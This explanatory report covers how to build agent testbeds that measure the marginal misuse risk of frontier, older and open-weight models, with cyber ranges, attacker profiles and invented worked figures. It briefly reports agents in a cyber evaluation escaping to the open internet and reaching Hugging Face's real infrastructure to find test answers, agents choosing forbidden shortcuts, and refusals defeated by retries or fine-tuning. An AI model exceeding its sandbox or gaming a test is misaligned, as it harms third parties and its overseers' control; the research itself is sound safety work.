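# Agent testbeds for independent misuse research: comparing frontier, lower-capability and open-weight models

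## What a misuse testbed is and what marginal risk means

A misuse testbed is a contained, reusable set of environments, tools, tasks and scoring rules. Researchers use it to measure how far an AI agent could carry out harmful work at a user's request. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using a tool, reading the result and choosing its next step. Researchers can also run several models through one testbed to see what a new model would add to what attackers already have. Most published comparisons concern cyber attacks, and there is less evidence on fraud, harassment and biology.

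Suppose that two agents get the same tools, the same task and the same budget, and only the model inside them differs. If their results differ run after run, the model is the likely reason. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, comes close to this design. The testers sent each agent into the same cyber range, a simulated computer network in which an agent attempts a multi-step attack. The range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for it. Each model's average came from 10 runs with a token budget of 100 million per run. (Tokens are fragments of text, and the token budget is the amount a model may read and write in one attempt, a rough measure of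 computing effort.)

One of the models was Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and which people can use only through interfaces that Anthropic controls. Another was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released for anyone to download in June 2026. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, so a level of skill that was behind one company's controls in late 2025 was available without them by the following summer. It was also cheaper, at an estimated $46 for a full run against about $85. However, GLM-5.2 matched the newer Opus 4.6 only up to step 11 and then stalled, and AISI could not tell from step counts whether a stalled agent lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

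The same method can compare a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) with a lower-capability model (an older, smaller or cheaper one used for comparison). UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both OpenAI models, solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists caveats, including that nobody was defending the network and that a router fault gave the agents an easier start than the designers intended. Both facts weaken any claim that these models could break into a well-run company. They affect the comparison less, provided that the older model failed despite having the same advantages.

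### Agents, scaffolds and misuse

A model's scaffold is the software around it, which supplies the prompts, tools, memory and agent loop. A good scaffold can matter as much as a better model, so a comparison that gives one model the better scaffold partly measures the scaffolds. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, the best outside scaffolds raised leading models' average success on a software-engineering test by almost 40% at the peak, in late 2024. Even the newest model in a bare scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent. The difference has since shrunk, but AISI could not determine why.

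Misuse means that a person directs the harm. An agent can also do damage that nobody asked for. In a well-known 2026 case, agents in a cyber evaluation were supposed to attack controlled test systems. In *The Attack, the Defender and the Same AI Capability*, fdaudens recounts that they instead got onto the open internet and reached the real infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of the test's answers. The skills involved are much the same as in misuse, but the remedy is different because there is no malicious customer to ban. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) separate misuse from accidents in a similar way in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that releasing a model's weights worsens that risk.

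### Why agents need different tests from chatbots

A tester can check a chatbot for misuse by asking for something dangerous and grading whether the model refuses and, if it does not, whether its answer is useful. An agent that agrees to help still has to carry out the task, and the harm comes when it completes the steps.

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as The Last Ones does, and an agent has a 95% chance of completing each one, independently of the rest. Its chance of finishing the whole attack is 0.95³², or about 19%. If its chance at each step rises to 99%, its chance of finishing rises to about 72%. Real steps vary in difficulty and agents can retry them, so these numbers don't predict actual success rates. Still, a four-point gain that would look small on a set of questions can separate an agent that usually fails from one that usually succeeds. AISI saw a similar pattern in its 2025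 tests of biological design, where agents could retrieve the components they needed from online databases but struggled to complete a design from start to finish.

Refusals are a weaker signal for agents as well. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model in AISI's July comparison, refused some of the narrower cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, says in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that a test of dangerous capabilities should show how a model's performance changes a credible threat pathway. Every actor starts with some of the skills and resources an attack needs, so the test should identify which of the missing ones the model supplies.

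A test of an agent working alone cannot show all of that, because it leaves out the human attacker. Measuring uplift, the improvement in a person's results when they have the model's help, requires a trial with people. In one AISI trial, non-experts wrote virology laboratory protocols. Those with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet. AISI did not measure uplift for Zero Energy, so that result concerns autonomous attacks and could understate what a skilled person might do with the same model.

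### Open weights and closed weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Users can reach a closed-weight model only through an interface that the developer controls, and most safeguards against misuse depend on that control. A developer can train either kind of model to refuse harmful requests. If the weights are closed, it can also run classifiers over every request, monitor accounts, ban abusers and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. It cannot be sure of doing any of these if the weights are open.

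Nobody can recall model weights once they are public, because other people have copies. A hosting site can take the file down, and UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes this as useful because it slows the spread, but it does not remove existing copies. The NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, gives the example of Mistral AI, which released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it. The developer also cannot monitor people who run the model on their own machines, because they send the developer no data to inspect.

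Open-weight models keep their refusal training when they are released, but AISI found that an attacker can undo current methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples. The practical obstacles are the expensive hardware and skilled staff that the largest models require, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of those models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. But they also point out that one capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the result, after which an ordinary user only has to download it.

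Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* describes work at Princeton's POLARIS Lab on how much an adversary can improve an agent by adapting it. Wei argues that testing a model exactly as released misses this potential improvement. The argument also applies to some closed-weight models, because several developers let customers fine-tune their models (train them further on the customer's own data). Closed weights also don't guarantee that safeguards hold, since AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested.

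### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the expected harm with a release minus the expected harm without it. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, called it the critical question about open models and judged the evidence on it to be quite limited. Two months later Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the question into a procedure of six steps, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security. One of their worked examples is the automated search for flaws in software:

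1. **Identify the threat.** Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that someone is. Here it could be a lone hacker, a small group or a state.
2. **Describe the existing risk without open models.** Attackers have long had automated tools for finding flaws, and they need only one flaw while defenders must guard against all of them.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Companies layer their protections, scan their own software and pay outsiders who report bugs.
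4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** In early 2024 the authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open models.
5. **Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk.** Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

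On this basis they judged the marginal risk to be low for software flaws. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models had made such images far easier for non-experts to produce and their safeguards were easy to remove. The judgment about software flaws is now dated, since an agent that breaks into a hardened network with no planted way in is reason enough to revisit the assumptions in step 6. The procedure still works well, partly because it makes analysts write down such assumptions so that later readers can check them.

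Kapoor and colleagues mainly criticised earlier studies for lacking a baseline, meaning what an attacker could already use if the developer withheld the model. They applied their framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. The biology study had shown that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. The same information was on the public internet, so this finding alone did not show whether the models added risk. AISI's virology trial avoids this problem by including an internet-only group. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the paper, researchers without a shared method "can end up talking past each other". Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework does not weigh the benefits of openness against the risk or account for dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

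The NTIA's 2024 report on open model weights counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from each of three baselines: comparable closed-weight models, smaller models and other technologies such as search engines, and open-weight models already in circulation. A testbed can apply this definition by running or measuring these baselines alongside the new model.

But the agency warned that releasing an unsafe model is not wise just because equally unsafe ones exist. It also noted that most research examines models that are already public, so evidence that would justify withholding a model might arrive only after its release. Governments have since tried to assess models earlier. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its American counterpart compared a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with others on a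 test of writing attack code. The assessment appeared on 23 July, about a week before the model's weights were due to be made public at the end of the month.

Later work has mostly tried to make marginal risk measurable. NIST, the US standards agency, released a second draft of its voluntary guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). ExecutiveGov reported that the draft clarified the marginal-risk framework and added appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's researchers simulated an attacker using the company's own open-weight model, gpt-oss. They trained away its refusals, trained it further in dangerous domains, and compared the result with three open-weight models and with OpenAI's closed-weight o3. Overall, the modified versions performed below o3. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor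 Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, expands the first of Kapoor and colleagues' steps by describing attackers with six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

Tse and colleagues raise a problem that the original framework did not address. If the baseline for each new model includes the previous one, every release in a series can look acceptable because it adds only a little risk, while the total risk keeps growing. They also observe that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models against baselines, nearly three years after the Stanford brief asked for this.

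### Who does this work, and what "independent" means

A developer that tests its own model chooses the tests and usually wants to release the model. Testing is independent when the people who choose the tasks, run them and publish the scores do not gain from the outcome and do not need the developer's consent to report it, a standard that few groups fully meet.

Government institutes come fairly close to independence, since they exist to inform governments and have no model to sell, but they still depend on developers for access. AISI tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards disabled, which requires the developer's cooperation if a model is closed-weight. It expects to test other companies' models later. AISI also keeps the details of high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot repeat the work. When UK AISI and partner countries tested agents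 for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, they compared an open-weight model with a closed-weight one without naming either.

University groups such as Wei's choose their own questions, and open-weight models suit them because they can modify these models without anyone's permission. Non-profits and research institutes also work outside the labs. METR, a non-profit, devised the method AISI uses to measure the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take humans. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts open-weight and closed-weight models on a single index of cyber ability in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. None of these groups can compel a company to hand over an unreleased model or one without safeguards.

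Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned the security firm Superagent.sh to carry out the *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and published it on its own blog. Ubicloud made none of the models, which is some reassurance, but readers cannot know whether it would have published an unwelcome result. Similar caution applies to Tse and colleagues' framework, which Concordia AI, a social enterprise, wrote with Z.AI. The framework presents the staged release of Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example to learn from.

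Developers' own reports are hard to compare, even when they are candid. Zhang writes that assessments before release routinely leave the attacker implicit or describe the attacker inconsistently, and that the tests behind companies' voluntary commitments vary greatly. If one company has a lone novice in mind and another a state programme, both can report a low risk and mean different things. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers and researchers to be open about methods and evaluations as well as weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss study included rival open-weight models but relied partly on internal evaluations that outsiders cannot rerun. Openness would not remove every obstacle, because no developer can switch off the safeguards on a competitor's closed-weight model, and readers may mistake the competitor's refusals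 for a lack of ability.

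## Stating the risk question and choosing the models to compare

Nobody can test whether a model is dangerous in general. The answer depends on who is using it, what they already know, how much money and time they have, what they want to do, and whether they can get the model without its safeguards. Researchers need to settle all of this before they run anything. A question they could actually test might read:

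> Five criminals have $100,000 and one week. They are good with AI tools but know little about their target, a medium-sized company whose customer records they want to steal. How much more often would they succeed with this model, if they could download it, than with the best tool they can get today?

Changing one detail of the risk question, such as the attacker's skill or budget, can change the answer. A professional intrusion team might gain little from the model, and a teenager with $50 might be unable to run it.

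### Describing the attacker

Developers are rarely this specific. Zhang read the frontier safety policies of 12 companies, which set out the dangerous abilities that would make a developer add safeguards or hold a model back. The AI company Magic gave one of the fullest descriptions of a cyber attacker, a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million worth of computing. Others wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining either term. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for either cyber attacks or weapons of mass destruction. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no such policies.

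Zhang's remedy is a taxonomy that describes each attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. An evaluator chooses a tier for every attribute before the test, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial, and these choices then constrain how the test runs.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | What it settles in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing products | Does things with AI that the field thought impossible | How hard testers work to draw out the model's ability |
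| Prior domain knowledge | None | Intuitive mastery | Which steps testers fill in, because this attacker would not need help with them |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 people or more | How many sessions and people take part |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large facilities built for the purpose | Which software and equipment the environment contains |
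| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | How much an attempt may cost, including its token budget |
| Time horizon | Under a day | Six months or more | How long an attempt may last |

The five criminals come from one of Zhang's two worked profiles. Their weak point is knowledge of the target, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model speeds up their research over several consecutive sessions. The other profile is a radicalised graduate microbiologist who works alone, has access to a university laboratory and less than $1,000, and can keep going for months. This person already knows the subject, so a quiz on biological facts would be a poor test. Zhang instead proposes planning tasks with participants who have real expertise. An evaluator who called both attackers "moderately capable" would probably use the same test for both.

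The tiers are less precise than they appear in the table. Zhang writes that the microbiologist has little experience of AI beyond consumer products, but the profile puts this person in the tier for people who run models themselves. This error matters because the taxonomy is aimed at open-weight releases, where it is very important whether someone can run a downloaded model. Some of the evidence for the tiers is also thin. The boundaries for money rely heavily on 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, and those for time combine how long terrorists planned with how long hackers stayed inside a network undetected. Zhang presents these figures as proxies. The tiers can also be combined in 12,500 ways, so evaluators still have to decide which few attackers are worth the expense of a test.

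A profile of this kind covers what attackers can do, but not how many of them exist, whom they would attack or how. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, define each scenario by an actor, a target and a vector, meaning the sequence of events that leads to the harm. Their nine scenarios range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states. To keep the list short, they dropped combinations they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. This is sensible but a little risky, because a sufficiently good agent could make such a combination realistic. They partly reduced this risk by pairing some scenarios, with the same type of attacker facing a small target in one and a large, better-defended target in the other.

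Access still needs settling. Tse and colleagues sort attackers by what they could do to a downloaded model:

- **Ordinary users** leave the weights alone and rely on published jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) and other ready-made tools.
- **Skilled developers** can retrain or edit a model on a single machine.
- **Professional teams** can retrain it fully and build agents around it.
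- **Well-resourced actors** have expertise, data and computing power comparable to a developer's.

Because one team can publish its modified copy, testers need a modified version even for ordinary users.

### From attackers to expected harm

Once the researchers have chosen the attackers, they can write marginal risk as a sum:

**Added harm = Σ N × (a − b) × h**

The sum is over types of attacker. For each type, N is the number of attempts per year, a is the success rate with the best tool available after the release, b is the success rate with the best tool available before it, and h is the average harm from one success.

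We assume that attackers use the best tool available to them, so if the new model is worse than what an attacker already has, the attacker keeps the old tool and a equals b. The bracket can therefore be zero but never negative. Real attackers may not choose the best tool. In two of Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios, the estimated harm was lower with the AI systems of 2025 than with no AI, partly because the simulated experts who supplied the estimates expected the tools to mislead attackers or slow them down.

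A testbed estimates only the bracketed part of the formula, and the estimate holds only under test conditions, with a simulated target and a particular set of tools. The number of attempts and the harm per success have to come from crime statistics, incident reports and expert judgement.

The bracket contains a subtraction rather than a ratio because a ratio doesn't show how many successful attacks a model adds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates the problem with causes of death. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Over 1,000 attempts, a model that raises attackers' success rate from 0.1% to 1% makes them ten times as successful but adds nine successes, while a model that raises the rate from 30% to 45% adds 150.

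Researchers also need to say what counts as one attempt. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a novice with less than $30,000 spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The choice of unit affects how far apart two models appear. If every agent run counts as an attempt, and one model succeeds in 30% of runs and another in 45%, the gap is 15 points. If an attempt is a campaign of ten independent runs and one success is enough, the rates become about 97% and 99.7%, and the gap shrinks to less than 3 points. Either unit works, but N and h have to use the same unit as the bracket.

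### What each arm of the comparison is for

The bracket is a difference between two tools. Testers can estimate it most cleanly by running a controlled experiment in which they change only the model. A full comparison has five kinds of arm.

In the **no-AI** arm, the attack relies on ordinary software, such as automated scanners, or on people working without a model. This arm shows what AI as a whole contributes. It is hard to run in an agent testbed, because without a model nothing operates the agent's tools, but it can be estimated from records. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion to Murray and colleagues' report, recommends starting from how often such attacks have happened, then adding case studies and having experts review the result. Murray and colleagues drew mostly on figures from the two or three years before attackers widely used AI, so their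 baseline describes past conditions, not current ones.

The **lower-capability model** is mainly a check on the testbed. If an old, weak model does as well as the newest one, the tasks may be too easy or the scaffold may account for most of the performance. If both fail everything, the tasks are too hard to reveal a difference. If scores rise steadily from the weaker model to the stronger one, it is more believable that the test measures something about ability.

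For a decision about releasing weights, the most important comparison is usually with the **best existing open-weight model**, because an attacker can already download and keep it. "Best" means best at this attack, after testers have put as much effort into modifying it as they put into the candidate. It may not be the model that ranks highest on a general leaderboard.

The **candidate** is the model whose release is under discussion. Tse and colleagues argue that testers should judge an open-weight candidate by the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from it through further training, and a closed-weight candidate as its developer runs it, with its refusals and monitoring in place.

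The comparison should include the best closed-weight model twice, once with safeguards on and once with them off. Tse and colleagues propose judging it only as deployed, which assumes that its safeguards hold. Requests about software flaws are a hard case, as Kapoor and colleagues note, because the same request can come from a criminal or from an engineer checking the company's own code, and a developer cannot easily block one without the other.

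Few published assessments use all five. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that different developers compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. Even a company that promises to measure marginal risk may not specify the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that it is often unclear whether the baseline includes today's AI systems and, if so, whether it includes the company's own. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that comparing a model with other available models can be more useful than the usual comparison with web search, but warns that such a baseline keeps rising.

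### A worked example

The figures below are invented. Suppose that testers have run every arm against the task of the five criminals.

| Tool (invented figures) | Success rate | Candidate's rate minus this rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software, no AI | 2% | +43 points |
| Older model | 10% | +35 points |
| Best open-weight model already public | 30% | +15 points |
| Candidate | 45% | – |
| Closed frontier model, safeguards on | 5% | +40 points |
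| Closed frontier model, safeguards off | 70% | −25 points |

Before the release, the best tool the criminals can get is the open-weight model with a 30% success rate. Publishing the candidate's weights raises the success rate to 45%, an increase of 15 percentage points. If such groups make 100 attempts a year and each success costs the victim $200,000, the added harm is 100 × 0.15 × $200,000, or $3 million a year.

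While the closed frontier model's safeguards hold, criminals who use it succeed 5% of the time. They do better with the open-weight model they already have, so they ignore the closed model and it adds nothing. If its safeguards fail, the success rate with the best available tool rises from 30% to 70%, so the closed model adds 40 points. It is therefore the least useful model in the table to these criminals if its safeguards hold and potentially the most useful if they fail, and a test of its ability alone would not reveal whether they hold.

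The answer for the candidate depends just as much on the baseline. A critic of the release could compare the candidate with ordinary software and report that it adds 43 points, or $8.6 million a year. A supporter could compare it with the closed model without safeguards and report that it adds nothing. Both calculations would be correct, but they would answer different questions. Which question applies depends on what the attackers can actually get.

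If the closed model's safeguards have failed and the criminals are already using it, the candidate adds nothing today. But the closed model's developer can repair the safeguards or withdraw the model, and the criminals would then turn to the next best tool. If the candidate's weights are public by then, they would fall back to 45% instead of 30%. A temporary failure of one company's safeguards is therefore a weak reason to treat a permanent release as harmless.

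The risk each event adds also depends on which happens first. If the candidate is already public when the closed model's safeguards fail, the failure raises the success rate by 25 points (from 45% to 70%) rather than 40. The two events together raise it by 40 points in either order, so an analyst who added the 15 from one calculation to the 40 from the other would count part of the risk twice.

Attackers are unlikely to all be in the same position. If a quarter of the attempts come from groups that can reliably bypass the closed model's safeguards, the candidate adds nothing for those attempts and 15 points for the rest, an average of 11.25 points. The formula sums over types of attacker to account for these differences.

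Safeguards also vary in how much effort it takes to defeat them. In Clymer and colleagues' method, a red team (people with an incentive to defeat the safeguards) records how long it takes to get harmful requests answered. The developer adds this time to the effort an attack already requires and estimates how many attackers would still go through with it. Strong safeguards reduce both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds. On this view, the closed model's success rate lies somewhere between 5% and 70%, depending on how patient the attackers are. Clymer and colleagues were writing about assistants that answer requests. An attack that uses an agent may need a jailbreak to keep working over many steps, which could make it harder to sustain.

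The formula also holds the number of attempts fixed, but a release could change it. An agent that does the tedious work might let the criminals attack two companies in the time one used to take. If attempts double to 200 a year while the success rate rises from 30% to 45%, successes go from 30 a year to 90. The release has then added 60 successes rather than 15, and the testbed's 15-point result would not show the difference. Murray and colleagues allow for changes in the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. They estimate all four and multiply them together. Because the factors multiply, they use logarithms to divide up the increase. By that method, the higher success rate accounts for about 37% of the tripling from 30 to 90, and the extra attempts for the other 63%.

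In the researchers' own scenarios, no single factor dominated, and AI seemed to increase both the quantity and the quality of attacks. They rightly advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Nine cybersecurity experts who estimated the effect of AI on one ransomware scenario disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. The researchers note that some of this difference could be an artefact, because a probability cannot exceed 100% and a count has no upper limit. Still, it suggests that the chance of success, which is the part of the formula that testbeds address, may already be better known than the other parts.

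The choice of baseline does not always matter as much as it does in the invented table. Zhang reports that in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, the larger gpt-oss model scored within 1.2 percentage points of the company's closed frontier model on practical knowledge of laboratory biology. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about the same, so choosing an open or a closed baseline made little difference on that test. A comparison with people who had no AI might have given a very different result, because the best models were within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

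### What else differs between models

Changing only the model is a weaker control than it appears, because two language models differ in many ways at once, unlike the pills in a drug trial, which can differ in one ingredient. Some of the differences between models have little to do with capability.

Besides ability, the most obvious difference between models is their willingness to comply, and testers can mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Differences in training data are harder to see. Kapoor and colleagues point out that test material can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score, and that outsiders cannot check for this unless the developer discloses the data. Open-weight releases often leave the data out. Models also differ in context length, the amount of text they can take into account at once. An agent on a long attack accumulates pages of tool output, and a model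 with a short context can no longer use what it found earlier. Smaller differences include the format a model uses to call tools, so a scaffold written for one company's models may cause errors with another's.

Whether these differences spoil a comparison depends on what the researchers want to know. If the question is how much a release would help attackers, testers should leave a longer context in, because attackers would benefit from it too. Memorised answers do distort the comparison, since they raise the test score but would be useless against a company that was not in the test. Whether to count differences in willingness depends on the type of model. Refusals are part of what attackers face when they use a closed-weight model, but an attacker can usually remove them from an open-weight model.

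To explain why one model did better, testers have to separate the causes. For example, they could limit the candidate to the older model's context length and run it again. Suppose its success rate falls from 45% to 30%. Then 15 points of its 35-point lead over the older model depended on the longer context, and the other 20 came from something else. Experiments like this help with forecasting, because a lead that depends on context length could disappear once somebody builds a scaffold that takes better notes for the older model.

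Another common response is to compare models from the same family, as AISI did on the Zero Energy range. Models from one developer are more likely to share a tool format and have similar training data and refusal rules, which leaves fewer rival explanations for a gap between them. But a newer generation usually has newer data and different training as well as greater ability, and its data may include public discussion of the tests its predecessor took.

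Comparing a small and a large version from the same release avoids some of this, but it brings back the problem of willingness. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between a model with and without its safeguards widens as models get larger. Suppose a small model scores 8% with its refusals and 10% without them, while its larger sibling scores 12% and 45%. Testers would find a difference of 4 percentage points between the two sizes if they left the refusals in place, and 35 if they removed them.

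A family comparison also cannot supply the baseline for a release. The best tool the five criminals have today may come from a different company, in a different country, with undisclosed training data. If the candidate's developer compares it only with its own previous model, which scores 10% in the invented table, it will report a gain of 35 points when the criminals would gain 15. The comparison can also understate the gain. If the developer's previous model had scored 40% but was never released, the comparison would show a gain of 5 points, although nobody outside the company could have used that model for an attack.

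## Building the environments, tasks and scoring

Once researchers have described the attacker and chosen the models, they can build the testbed. It needs an environment for the agent to act in, tools, a set of tasks, a scaffold, a budget, a scorer and logs. It helps to settle these in roughly that order, because early choices limit later ones. For example, if the agent only sees imitation web pages, no scorer can measure whether it could break into a real web server.

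Cyber tests vary in how much of an attack they include. *PACEbench* (2025) lists quizzes on security knowledge, exercises in writing attack code, capture-the-flag puzzles (breaking into a system to find hidden text), attacks on known flaws in real software, and simulated multi-step break-ins.

Four testbeds illustrate the main choices. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains many fairly simple tasks across 11 kinds of harm, including fraud and harassment. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) covers a single skill in depth, turning a known software flaw into a working attack. AISI's range, The Last Ones, covers an entire attack on one company network. Liu, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University built *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which combines break-ins through websites with attacks that spread across internal networks, and released the whole testbed openly.

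| Testbed | What the agent acts on | Tasks | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Imitation tools with no outside effects | 110 basic tasks, or 440 with variants | Meeting the conditions on a rubric |
| ExploitBench | Real builds of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome | 41 known flaws | Reaching any of 16 milestones |
| The Last Ones | A simulated company network with about 20 machines | One attack with 32 steps | Each step completed |
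| AgentCyberRange | 15 real web applications and 8 simulated company networks | 110 vulnerabilities and 156 internal machines | Each vulnerability exploited or machine taken over |

### Environment and tools

The cheapest environment consists of imitation tools. One AgentHarm task tells the agent to find someone who makes forged passports and to email an order. The search tool is a few lines of code that return invented addresses whenever the query mentions a passport, and the email tool sends nothing. AgentHarm has 104 of these tools. Each task needs two to eight of them, usually in a fixed order because one tool's result is the next one's input. In September 2024, running GPT-4o on the public test set cost between $1 and $4.

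Simulated tools make crime look easier than it is. An agent that tries to contact a forger in the real world might get no reply, or might reach an undercover police officer. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore call their tasks proxies for harm and say that being able to complete them is not in itself a dangerous ability.

The name of a simulated tool can also change an agent's behaviour. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents with legitimate goals would take a forbidden shortcut when the permitted tool kept failing. This is not misuse, but one finding applies to any testbed with simulated tools. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% on the measure of choosing the harmful tool when its name revealed the harm, and 59.3% when the name sounded innocent, even though the tool and the warnings about it were the same. Testers who rename a tool between testing two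 models could mistake the effect of the name for a difference between the models.

Lee and Brumley used real software with its normal defences switched on. For each flaw, the agent gets the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed the problem. This is the position of an attacker who studies an update and tries to exploit the flaw before everyone has installed it. The agent has six tools, for reading the instructions, running commands, listing files, reading files, writing files and submitting work for grading. It can alter and rebuild its own copy of the program, but the grader runs each submission on separate copies that the agent cannot touch, so the agent gains nothing by weakening its own.

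A company network is harder to imitate. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained why the institute moved on from capture-the-flag puzzles. Most of these puzzles run in a few containers, which are lightweight packages of software, and nearly all use Linux. The containers can usually all reach each other, so an agent can map the whole system with a quick scan. Attacking a real company involves tedious exploration, dead ends, and documents on one machine that help with breaking into another. Puzzle designers leave these out because human players would find them boring. AISI chose to build its ranges from virtual machines, which are complete simulated computers. They can run Windows and other operating systems, and the builders can put firewalls between parts of the network.

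The machines in The Last Ones are spread over four subnets, or separate sections of the network. The agent starts with network access but, The Decoder reports, no credentials. It has to explore, find flaws, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it controls the whole network.

Liu and colleagues used containers for their eight ranges but connected them through isolated virtual networks, so an agent cannot see everything from its starting point. Of the 156 machines, 113 are decoys that play no part in the intended attack. Some ranges include antivirus software or a simulated defender. Containers can therefore reproduce more of a company network than Ghanem's account suggests, and they are easy to deploy, which is useful for an open testbed. However, the ranges leave out attacks on Windows domains, which many companies use to manage staff accounts. Linux containers would be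 poorly suited to testing such attacks.

Agents in these ranges get the usual software of a penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems), with short instructions for each program. Agents may not use every tool they are given. On the web tasks, all the agents had the same tools, but only GPT-5.5 visibly used software for discovering hidden pages.

Environments also contain bugs. In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, officials from several countries ran two open-source models on capture-the-flag tasks. The models ran into faults in the virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The testers thought more capable models would probably have found a way round the faults. A fault that stops only the weaker model seriously distorts a comparison, because it widens the gap for reasons unrelated to the attack. To catch such faults, a person or a script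 can complete every task on the finished testbed before any model attempts it.

If a task downloads the latest version of a component each time it runs, an update can break the task or patch the flaw the agent is supposed to find. Lee and Brumley pinned the version of every component they identified, so a team rebuilding the environment years later should get the original versions.

### How difficult the tasks should be

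If one model's odds of solving any task are three times another's, how easily testers can detect the difference depends on the task's difficulty. The last column shows roughly how many runs of each model they would need for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Weaker model succeeds | Stronger model succeeds | Gap | Runs needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
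| 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 points | 800 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 points | 55 |
| 95% | 98.3% | 3.3 points | 470 |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but it is almost invisible on very hard and very easy tasks, where a tester with ten runs would probably conclude that the models were equal. The idea of a constant odds ratio comes from item response theory, an educational testing method that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the same answers. NIST reports cyber ability on a scale inspired by this method, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task.

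A task set should cover a wide range of difficulty, because nobody knows beforehand how capable a new model will be. UK AISI compared open-weight and closed-weight models on 70 narrow tasks at four levels: 18 for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years of experience, and 8 for experts with more than ten.

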